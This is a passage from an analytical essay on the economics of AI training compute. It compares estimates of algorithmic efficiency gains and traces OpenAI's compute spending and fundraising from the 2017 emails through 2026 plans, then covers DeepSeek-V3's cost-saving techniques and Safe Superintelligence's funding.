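The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of its Technical Governance Team. For each of several levels of ability, Scher found the first model to reach it and the later models that reached it with successively less training computation. He fitted a line to each series and combined the slopes. The median fall in the computation needed was 16-fold a year, and an average using his own weights was about 60-fold. He took neither number literally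 and guessed 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200.

A reader objected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used computation so wastefully that imitators could easily improve on them. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got an average of 44 instead of 60, while the median stayed at 16. The reader accepted that this objection was wrong but still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because later developers may train their models to do well on popular tests.

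Scher's rate describes catching up, which is easier than reaching an ability first. The follower knows the goal is possible and can often learn from the leader's model. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's ability with about 3 percent of the training computation. The 3 percent figure excludes the computation used to train BERT, whose outputs DistilBERT learned from.

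Higher running costs also offset some of the savings in training. Scher compared two Chinese models released seven and a half months apart, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer one was better and needed about a tenth of the training computation, but it wrote so much more text while working out its answers that it cost more to use. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises a similar problem with several published rates of three- or fourfold a year, which look consistent but mix the cost of training a model with the cost of running it.

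Epoch AI's best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The essay calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". One problem is that laboratories with more computation also tend to have better software, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the growth rate in Ho's 2024 study up to nine times too high.

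### A few large gains

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold improvement by reproducing it. They replaced the newer parts of a modern Transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the newer parts reduced the computation by less than half. If the savings had multiplied, all the improvements together, including the move from recurrent networks known as LSTMs to Transformers, would have made training 21.7 times more efficient. The measured gain was only 7.9-fold, because some of the improvements overlapped. Even with generous estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested, the total was less than 100-fold.

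The missing gain appeared in experiments that varied the size of the models. At about 10^15 FLOP, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. At a lower loss, which took the Transformer roughly 30 times as much computation to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its benefit grows with computation. Most of the other changes helped small and large models about equally.

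They extended these trends to 1.3 x 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that size, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling by 3.7, and scale-independent improvements by 2.6. The total reduction is a factor of about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. Josephson reached a similar conclusion mainly by reviewing earlier research. He attributed perhaps 99 percent of the historical gains to advances that need a lot of computation, while three scale-independent advances made a small model only 3.5 times as efficient.

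These results need confirmation from larger experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 352-fold figure depends on the trend continuing for another five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI used the team's earlier figures to calculate a total gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP, which suggests how sensitive such extrapolations are. Nobody has put much effort into tuning LSTMs for large runs, and better settings might reduce the Transformer's advantage. However, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the difference between the exponents by 25 percent.

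If they are right, part of what looks like steady invention is growth in hardware. The computation used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows in proportion to FLOP^0.35, a fourfold increase in computation raises that advantage by more than 60 percent, even without new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a rise of 63 percent a year for one type of Transformer compared with LSTMs, but no yearly improvement for the same models compared with ordinary Transformers. A project that already uses Transformers therefore cannot get that gain again.

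Better data is the main rival explanation. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that developers mostly improved by training on cleaner and more useful text. Patel and Han tested this by choosing one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and training models on different combinations. At 10^19 FLOP, less than half of what the larger 2017 Transformer took, the newer text made training 12 times more efficient and the newer recipe 3.7 times. As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the gains overlapped, so together they came to about 15-fold over six years (1.57-fold a year) rather than 44-fold, the product of the two.

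Patel and Han thought recipes probably matter more in large models than this comparison implies. Many of the recent changes were meant to keep training stable on huge clusters, which has little value in a small run. They suspected that careful selection of text, by contrast, matters less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything. Epoch AI believes that both data and scale matter. It notes that models improved a great deal over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

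The example from the first section shows how much a project's budget depends on the choice of rate. The final system in that example would need 10^28 FLOP with today's software, and the price of computation falls by a factor of 1.4 each year.

| What the rate describes | Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Cost after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57-fold | $430 million |
| Reconstruction from experiments, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold | $130 million |
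| Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | $32 million |
| The most capable models, from combined test scores | 6-fold | $2 million |
| Catching up, median | 16-fold | $40,000 |
| Catching up, weighted average | 60-fold | $200 |

The last two rows apply only after someone else has built the system at full cost, so $200 is not a realistic budget for building a superhuman AI. Even then, four years is a long time to extrapolate a rate that Scher measured over about two. A project that wants to be first has to use the other rows, and the top row is probably closest to what it will see in its own small experiments.

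### What this means for starting small

The formula in the first section uses a single number for the gain in software efficiency, but with scale-dependent innovations the gain depends on the size of the run. A project would see modest efficiency gains in its early experiments and much larger ones in its final training run, so the final system might need less compute than the early work suggests.

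Small experiments can reveal a good idea even when its benefit depends on scale. The modern Transformer already had a nearly eightfold advantage at 10^15 FLOP, which a single P100 at full speed could perform in under two minutes. A small team could easily have noticed this, but it would have had much more trouble discovering that the advantage would reach several hundredfold, or persuading anyone to pay for a run large enough to prove it. Goertzel had faced a similar problem in 2010.

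A method that does worse than its rivals in small models but better in large ones would be a more serious problem, because a small team would discard it. Gundlach and colleagues think such methods could exist. There is little evidence of how many, since laboratories rarely pay for a large run of a method that has failed every small test. The risk is greatest for a project that chooses its whole design on weak hardware and then stops looking at alternatives. Such a project could reduce the risk by keeping a few of the most promising rejected methods and retesting them whenever it gets a bigger machine.

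Weak hardware is therefore adequate for inventing and debugging a design, but poorly suited to making the final choice between designs. The experiments that guide that choice need their own budget item, between the cheap early work and the final run. Meta's scaling experiments for Llama 3 were of this kind, and would cost about $66,000 at the first section's price of 10^18 FLOP per dollar. A small organisation could afford that, but Barnett's figures suggest that it might need to repeat such an experiment many times, including for ideas that fail.

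### Cheaper for followers, better for leaders

Better software and cheaper chips also help a project's rivals. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance, for the richest laboratory as much as for the poorest.

Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which almost any student could afford. A laboratory that still had $1,000 could train a better classifier by then, and one that had increased its budget could train an even better one.

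Suppose three projects can spend $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000 on training, and the cost of reaching a given ability falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, as in the first section. When the richest project reaches a new ability for $1 billion, the second has to wait about 3.2 years to afford it, and the third about 6.4 years. During that time, the richest project can keep improving, even if its budget never grows.

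Ho and colleagues estimate that, with training computation held constant, software improvements alone add about 0.3 units of ability a year on their scale, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. At that pace, a laboratory could progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in about three and a half years without buying more computation. The most capable models improved faster, by 0.55 units a year, because their developers were also increasing the size of their training runs.

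Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone has equal access to better methods. In practice, leading laboratories keep some of their methods secret and have raised their spending faster than others, and both widen the gap between them and everyone else. Methods that help more at larger scales would widen it further, even if every method were public. Gundlach and colleagues think software for training runs of 10^16 FLOP may have become only about 20 times more efficient over roughly a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law over ten years. For a run the size of a notable model in 2023, they put the software gain at about 3,360-fold, roughly 170 times as much.

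The gap between the leader and a small project closes where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader in that field gains almost nothing from a better program. No comparable ceiling is known for an AI that designs other AIs. If the first such system has a decisive advantage, as Yudkowsky expected, a small project gains little from being able to afford the same system three years later.

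A leader can also remove the gap by publishing its model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama, so that other people can run and modify the model without paying for its training. A seed AI project with eight GPUs could then start working on self-improvement with a smaller published model, and rent more hardware for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The project would depend on the laboratory to keep publishing, and the project's rivals would have the same starting point.

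## OpenAI: how a laboratory's compute budget and fundraising grew

A laboratory that wants to be first has to pay for its own experiments as well as the final training run. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In May 2026 Brockman testified in court that OpenAI's computing costs had risen from roughly $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). That is an increase of about 1,700 times in nine years, or a doubling every ten months.

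Brockman was testifying because Musk had sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The case made many internal emails public. Both sides were selective: Musk's lawyers chose exhibits that supported his claims, and OpenAI published emails that supported its defence. The two collections are mostly consistent about hardware.

| Year | Main system | Hardware or training computation | Compute spending that year | Main source of funds |
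|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Early research | Discounted cloud servers | Not public | Donors |
| 2017 | Dota 2 program for one-on-one games | 600 GPUs in July | About $30 million | Donors |
| 2018 | OpenAI Five, for full Dota 2 teams | Servers rented from Google | Not public | Donors |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | About 10^23 FLOP | Not public | Microsoft |
| 2022 | ChatGPT | Enough servers for 6 million daily users by early 2023 | Not public | Microsoft |
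| 2024 | GPT-4.5, released in early 2025 | Final runs costing about $500 million in all | About $5 billion for research, plus the cost of serving users | Microsoft and subscriptions |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | A smaller final run than GPT-4.5's | About $17 billion | Investors and $13 billion of revenue |
| 2026 | GPT-6 | Probably a larger final run than GPT-4.5's | About $50 billion expected | A $122 billion funding round and revenue |

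### Donations and discounted computers

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. According to OpenAI's post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

Cloud companies sold OpenAI computing at large discounts, so this money bought more. GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, found that Amazon had supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million. Microsoft then won OpenAI's business by offering $60 million of computing for $10 million, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). OpenAI had no product and few results in 2016. In an internal presentation, Microsoft justified the discount mainly by the publicity that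 a famous AI laboratory would bring to its cloud service, Azure.

In February 2016 Sutskever, who led the research, wrote to Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He added that computers might also be too slow, "but we can't tell". He thought large clusters were well worth having, but less important than the people who produce the ideas. This was close to McCarthy's view, but within 17 months Sutskever had largely adopted Moravec's.

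### The 2017 emails

*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) contains the emails that record this change. Sutskever explained in June 2017 that a big cluster had once let researchers run many experiments at the same time but not finish a large one any sooner, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors on a single experiment, which could be 100 times larger and still take about as long. He thought this had made the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory needed 10 to 100 times larger, and he credited 95 percent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly.

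OpenAI's work on Dota 2 had made the shortage obvious. Each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, even though the program used a very small neural network and played only a simplified one-on-one game. Sutskever expected experiments for the full five-on-five game to be at least ten times larger, and he wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months.

In July he added that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers struggle to keep its details in mind and improve it. If it takes less time, they use a bigger model. A laboratory's hardware therefore limits the size of the models its researchers can practically experiment with. OpenAI had 600 GPUs and he wanted 5,000. An experiment that would occupy 5,000 GPUs for ten days would take 83 days on 600, even if they worked together perfectly.

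The purchase would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that, but thought AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. He still listed several missing ideas, such as how to make a system curious or able to apply what it learned about one thing to another, but he now believed that researchers would find the right algorithms if they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days.

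His estimate of the total cost deserves no more trust than the estimates based on the brain. In the same email, he predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and that hardware for neural networks would become ten times faster every year for four or five years. OpenAI has since spent far more than $10 billion on computing, mostly to rent hardware rather than buy it.

It is also unclear when OpenAI concluded that it needed billions of dollars *a year*. In its March 2024 post, OpenAI dates this to early 2017, but Sutskever, in his July email, gives $10 billion as an upper limit for the whole project. In the published emails, Musk made the explicit demand for "billions per year" in December 2018, after he had left OpenAI.

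OpenAI couldn't have used billions in 2017. In private notes from that November, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman wrote that it needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money "wouldn't make us move faster". OpenAI had accepted that the final system would be hugely expensive, but its next step would cost at most 1.5 percent of the $10 billion. It needed to find a kind of funder who could pay for the later steps too.

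### Microsoft's refusal and its first billion

On 11 August 2017, OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that this was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. He and the other founders had agreed that this step should be a for-profit company. Talks about forming the company failed in September because, by OpenAI's account, Musk wanted majority ownership, the job of chief executive and control of the board. He stopped his donations, which OpenAI's lawyer later put at $5 million a quarter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs.

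Musk warned Brockman that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion figure. In early 2018, Brockman found that the people he spoke to were willing to donate but much more interested in investing. A donor never gets the money back, but an investor who thinks success is unlikely may still put money in for a share of the profits. Goertzel's supporters in 2010 were interested but not confident, and he offered them little to invest in.

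After the Dota victory that August, Altman asked Microsoft for computing worth about $300 million at list prices to train a program for the five-player game. According to Windows Central, Jason Zander, who ran Azure, replied that the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million of extra revenue to make sense. Other executives doubted that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Microsoft declined, and OpenAI rented from Google instead.

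In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company, controlled by its nonprofit, that could take investment but limited each investor's profit. That July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option to invest a second billion. In return Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a licence to sell OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he and Scott had decided OpenAI's work on Transformers and large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Scott had also discovered how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models, and was "very, very worried".

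OpenAI still had no major product, so Microsoft was paying for a research direction and for protection against a rival. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected the largest profits to come from renting computing to OpenAI rather than from the investment itself. Yudkowsky had hoped to rent his supercomputer from a sympathetic owner, and OpenAI found one that also provided the money for the rent. OpenAI gave up some of its independence in return. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent of the company's capital, which gave it an effective veto over major decisions less than two years after OpenAI had refused to give Musk control.

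### Revenue becomes the evidence

In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. By 2022, its executives wanted commercial results. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that Altman had described a $100 million revenue target as important for securing Microsoft's next investment, which could be as large as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales staff to meet the target.

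OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the chatbot reached 100 million users within two months. Microsoft invested the $10 billion in January 2023. The two companies had been negotiating since the previous summer, before ChatGPT's release, but the chatbot's popularity gave Microsoft much better evidence that it would recover its investment. That popularity also left OpenAI short of hardware to serve users, a need unrelated to research. Altman told Nadella that OpenAI could serve only 6 million people a day and had turned away 50 million who tried to sign up.

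The later rounds were far larger. In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI announced on 31 March that the completed round had raised $122 billion and valued the company at $852 billion. By then investors could look at actual sales, which came to $13 billion in 2025, $3 billion more than OpenAI had projected, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters.

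Amazon rents out computers and Nvidia makes GPUs, so $80 billion of the first $110 billion came from OpenAI's suppliers. They can expect some of it to return as sales, as Hood expected in 2019. GeekWire cites a report by The Information that Microsoft received more than $30 billion in revenue from its OpenAI partnership between 2023 and 2025. That is over twice the roughly $13 billion it agreed to invest, although the revenue includes sales of Microsoft's own AI products and is not all profit. Suppliers can justify funding a project that a donor or an ordinary investor would consider too risky, but if it fails, they lose both their investment and a major customer.

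### Experiments, final runs and users

A laboratory with a popular product needs computing power to run experiments, train the models it releases, and answer users' questions. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, which covers the first two. About $500 million of that, or 10 percent, paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The other $4.5 billion went to scaling experiments, artificial training data, basic research and similar work.

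This breakdown is an estimate by Epoch AI, not a figure published by OpenAI. Epoch started from press reports of total compute costs and estimated the cost of renting enough computers to train each model OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025, a period that doesn't exactly match the calendar year. More importantly, Epoch counted a run as final only if it produced a version OpenAI released. A huge run that failed, or one whose model stayed inside the company, would belong to the other 90 percent. The figures therefore do not mean that OpenAI spent nine times as much on small experiments as on large runs.

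Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much OpenAI spent on compute for users in 2025. Epoch AI describes the $50 billion compute budget for 2026 as roughly triple the 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. It also cites a projection of about $9 billion for research compute that year. The remaining $8 billion or so, a little under half, would mostly have gone to serving users. OpenAI's accounts show about $19 billion of research and development costs in 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Such costs normally include salaries, so the two research figures may be compatible, but actual spending on research compute could also have been higher than projected.

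Research compute can grow even when the final training run shrinks. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI got more improvement from the later stages of training and did not take the time to scale them up. But OpenAI's spending on research compute nearly doubled, from about $5 billion to $9 billion, so GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

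This changes the budget of any project that hopes to do cheap research and raise money for big hardware only at the end. In the first section's example, the final run would cost about $32 million after four years. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, the research behind it would cost another $290 million, and the project would need that money before it had a final design to show anyone. Yudkowsky's plan has the same gap. It budgeted for renting the final supercomputer but not for dozens of earlier runs on a similar machine to choose the design.

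One company's spending in one year does not establish a general rule. A laboratory racing its rivals probably runs some experiments that a more patient one would skip. Epoch AI notes that a follower can also skip much of this exploration by learning from the leader which choices worked.

### Plans through 2030

OpenAI's reported plans for computing grew more than fivefold between September 2025 and September 2026.

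| Reported | Planned compute spending | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | More than $150 billion, 2025 through 2030 | A report by The Information |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion through 2030 | An unnamed person who spoke to Reuters |
| July 2026 | About $750 billion through 2030 | An unnamed person who spoke to The Wall Street Journal |
| September 2026 | About $856 billion, 2026 through 2030 | A company presentation seen by the Financial Times |

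Fortune (2025) reported the first figure, and The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026) reported the second. torre.news' *OpenAI resets spending expectations, tells investors compute target is around $600 billion* (2026) notes that the $600 billion was down from the $1.4 trillion OpenAI had promoted earlier. Quartz (2026) attributes the rise to $750 billion to new contracts with cloud companies. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, dates the presentation to July, so the highest figure may be no newer than the one before it.

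OpenAI declined to comment on the presentation. Brockman's figure of $50 billion for 2026 is more reliable because he gave it under oath. If both numbers are right, about $806 billion remains for the following four years, an average of about $200 billion a year.

The presentation forecasts $840 billion of revenue from 2026 through 2030, so computing alone would cost more than OpenAI expects to earn. Another $262 billion of other spending brings the shortfall to $278 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. Even this assumes that yearly revenue grows about 77 percent a year for four years, from $36 billion to $350 billion. The $122 billion from March would run out in 2028 under the same forecast.

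Recent results give mixed evidence about that forecast. Revenue rose roughly 50 percent from the previous quarter, to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the adjusted operating loss also rose slightly, to $10.9 billion. These figures come from documents that OpenAI gave investors, as reported in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* (Jin). In October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Revenue from completed quarters is therefore a better guide than annualised figures to whether OpenAI can afford its hardware.

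The round OpenAI began to seek in September also fell short. News reports, all citing unnamed sources, first gave a target of at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI then reportedly cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, partly because investors had become more worried about the cost of AI infrastructure. It had reportedly received about $11 billion by 6 November, but The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* found no written statement from the company confirming this. A few days later, CNBC's sources put the total at $15 billion and the valuation at $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

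Fifteen billion dollars is 500 times what OpenAI spent on computing in 2017, but it would pay for less than four months of computing at the 2026 rate. OpenAI also postponed its initial public offering. Altman attributed the delay to concerns about AI safety, and CNBC's sources expected the offering in 2027.

### Whether large contracts limit the research

OpenAI has committed to buying $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, and Fortune (2025) reports another $38 billion deal with Amazon. A critic could argue that such commitments lock a laboratory into methods that use a lot of hardware. If a researcher found how to build an equally good model with a hundredth of the computation, OpenAI would still owe the $250 billion. Its managers therefore have reason to favour ideas that improve with more computing power and to neglect ideas that would make the contracts look unnecessary. Investors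 who paid for a plan based on giant data centres may not welcome a change either. Revenue targets such as the one in 2022 also take staff away from speculative research.

OpenAI would have little reason to reject a more efficient method, because GPUs can run many kinds of program and the same machines could then run more experiments, serve more users or train a better model. OpenAI has also changed direction before. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI would soon treat its main Dota method as complete and was making fast progress on language, and seven months later Microsoft invested in the language work. GPT-5's smaller final training run is a more relevant example, because OpenAI chose it after raising billions of dollars to expand its hardware.

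This reply is convincing for methods that benefit from spare computing power, but it is weaker if an efficient method spreads to rivals, who could offer similar models without the same debts and force prices down. OpenAI would then have less revenue to pay for the same contracts, and its managers could foresee this when deciding which research to support. The company has already cut the prices of its latest models to win customers. The 2024 figures do not show how much this matters in practice, because they do not separate research on efficient methods from preparation for the next big run. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which has raised far less money and has no product to sell.

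## DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence: research with less hardware than rivals

Moravec had almost no examples of groups working on the same problem at the same time with very different computers. Two companies now come closer to providing one. DeepSeek, in China, trained a leading language model on chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US export rules. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Sutskever's new company, has a fraction of OpenAI's money and is looking for a better way to train AI.

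### DeepSeek's $5.6 million run

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports the cost of a final training run in unusual detail. The company used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. An H800 calculates about as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The costs below assume that DeepSeek rented each chip for $2 an hour. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word.

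| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Further training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B used 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3's. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 outperformed the other open models and roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those two models had been on sale for months, so DeepSeek was catching up and already knew that this level of performance was possible.

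The $5.6 million excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and its experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It counts only GPU-hours, so it also leaves out salaries. Buying the cluster instead would cost about $61 million for the chips alone, at the $30,000 per chip assumed in the first section.

Some of the excluded research used a lot of compute. To check that a number format that needs less compute would not harm training, DeepSeek trained models similar to two of its older ones on about a trillion tokens each, and compared the results with training in the usual format. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per token for each parameter in use, which gives 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP for V3. The larger of the older models, V2, used 21 billion parameters for each token. Training a similar model in both formats would take about 2.5 x 10^23 FLOP, or 8 percent of the V3 run, and cost around $400,000. Barnett's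 estimate for the experiments behind multi-head latent attention, another DeepSeek technique, equals a further 5 percent of the V3 run. Both ideas worked, and the amount DeepSeek spent on ideas that failed is unknown.

If DeepSeek had divided its computing as OpenAI did in 2024, with a tenth going to final runs, developing V3 would have cost about $56 million in computing. The true figure could be lower, because a follower can skip some exploratory research, or much higher. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the size of one cluster but not the company's total stock of chips. It is good evidence that a final run can be cheap, but not that DeepSeek did its research on weak hardware.

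### How DeepSeek saved computation

An ordinary Transformer uses all its parameters for every token. V3 is a "mixture of experts", which means that most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. In each of these layers, a router scores 256 experts and picks the best eight for each token, and one more expert processes every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the computation per token of an ordinary network the same size. The saving for a given level of ability is smaller, since the ordinary network would probably learn more from the same text.

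This design works badly if the router keeps choosing the same experts, because the chips that hold them fall behind while other chips wait. Developers usually discouraged this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the program lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The number affects which experts the router chooses but not how much weight their output gets.

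The FP8 number format stores each number in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which in theory doubles the speed of a calculation. Eight bits cover only a narrow range, so programs normally rescale a whole block of numbers to make the largest one fit. If one number is 1,000 times larger than the others, rescaling shrinks the others almost to zero. DeepSeek rescaled the numbers in much smaller groups, often of 128, so that an extreme value could distort only the numbers in its own group.

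Rounding errors also build up when a chip adds thousands of products. In one test with sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek fixed this by moving the running total into a more precise format after every 128 terms. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. With these precautions, the training loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training.

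The experts for one token may be on several machines, and moving data over the slow links between H800s took about as long as the calculations. A chip that waited for the data before continuing would be idle about half the time. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that sends the data for one piece of work while the chip computes another. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four machines.

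Multi-head latent attention saves memory when the finished model runs. To avoid rereading a conversation for each new word, a Transformer stores numbers for every earlier token. DeepSeek's method stores these numbers in compressed form and reconstructs what it needs. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), this reduces the stored data by up to 93.3 percent, so the same memory could hold up to 15 times as much text. DeepSeek also serves its users on H800s, and any chips this frees could go to research.

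Few of these ideas were entirely new. Google researchers had published mixtures of experts years earlier, and others had trained smaller models in 8 bits. DeepSeek mostly made existing ideas work together in a very large training run, though multi-head latent attention is its clearest original discovery. As with the image networks designed for phones, tight hardware limits gave DeepSeek a reason to look for more efficient methods. Finding such methods is a narrower achievement than finding a new kind of AI, which a seed AI project would have to do.

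### What the chip shortage cost DeepSeek

To work around the H800's slower links, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processors on each chip, about 15 percent, just to move data. Its engineers also had to write much of the communication software themselves. They might have spent that time on other research if they had been able to buy chips with faster links.

The V3 cluster was also too small for the largest training runs of the time. Training Llama 3.1 405B on it would have taken about 21 months. In 2017 Sutskever thought that useful experiments take at most ten days. In that time the cluster could do less than a fifth of V3's pre-training, even with no other jobs running. DeepSeek could therefore test ideas at a respectable scale, but not at Meta's scale.

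Delays are much harder to establish, because companies rarely publish the experiments they could not run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still concentrates on efficiency, now for texts of up to a million tokens. In DeepSeek's comparison of Chinese report writing, V4-Pro won 350 of 527 contests against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost 162. DeepSeek was evidently still competitive with a far richer company at this task, though it ran the comparison itself and in Chinese, where it has most reason to do well. The result cannot show whether more chips would have made V4 better or allowed DeepSeek to finish it sooner.

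Chinese chips could eventually ease the shortage. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training all the parameters of the V4 models on a large system of Huawei's Ascend chips. But post-training took only 0.2 percent of V3's GPU-hours, and even if its share is much larger for V4, success at this stage does not show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for pre-training.

### Safe Superintelligence's money and machines

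SSI has raised far more than DeepSeek's published costs would suggest a newcomer needs.

| When | Money raised | Valuation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Google's AI chips, called TPUs |
| Early 2025 | About $2 billion | $30 billion to $32 billion | TPUs |
| July 2026 | Undisclosed, reportedly $5 billion | $32 billion before the deal | Access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin computers |

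SSI had about 20 employees at the time of its second funding round, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The company had said it would release no products until it had built a superintelligence. Sutskever told associates he had found a "different mountain to climb". James Cham, an investor whose firm had not put money into SSI, called it "super-high risk" but thought success might change the world.

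Reports differ on the size of SSI's third funding round. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* cites a source who put Nvidia's investment at several billion dollars. According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, The Economist's figure is $5 billion, which brings SSI's total funding to $8 billion. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gave a total of $7 billion and a staff of more than 50.

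Even the $3 billion that SSI had before Nvidia invested would have paid for more than 500 training runs the size of V3's. SSI's hardware was weak only compared with OpenAI's or Google's. Its record therefore provides little evidence about projects as small as Yudkowsky's, which had $100,000.

### Sutskever's case for enough computing power

In November 2025, Patel asked in *Ilya Sutskever* how a company of SSI's size could compete. Sutskever answered by dividing recent history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money. They knew that more data and computation would produce a better model, whereas research might produce nothing. Sutskever said that everyone therefore began doing the same thing. He thought that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not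 transform everything, so the field was returning to research, "just with big computers".

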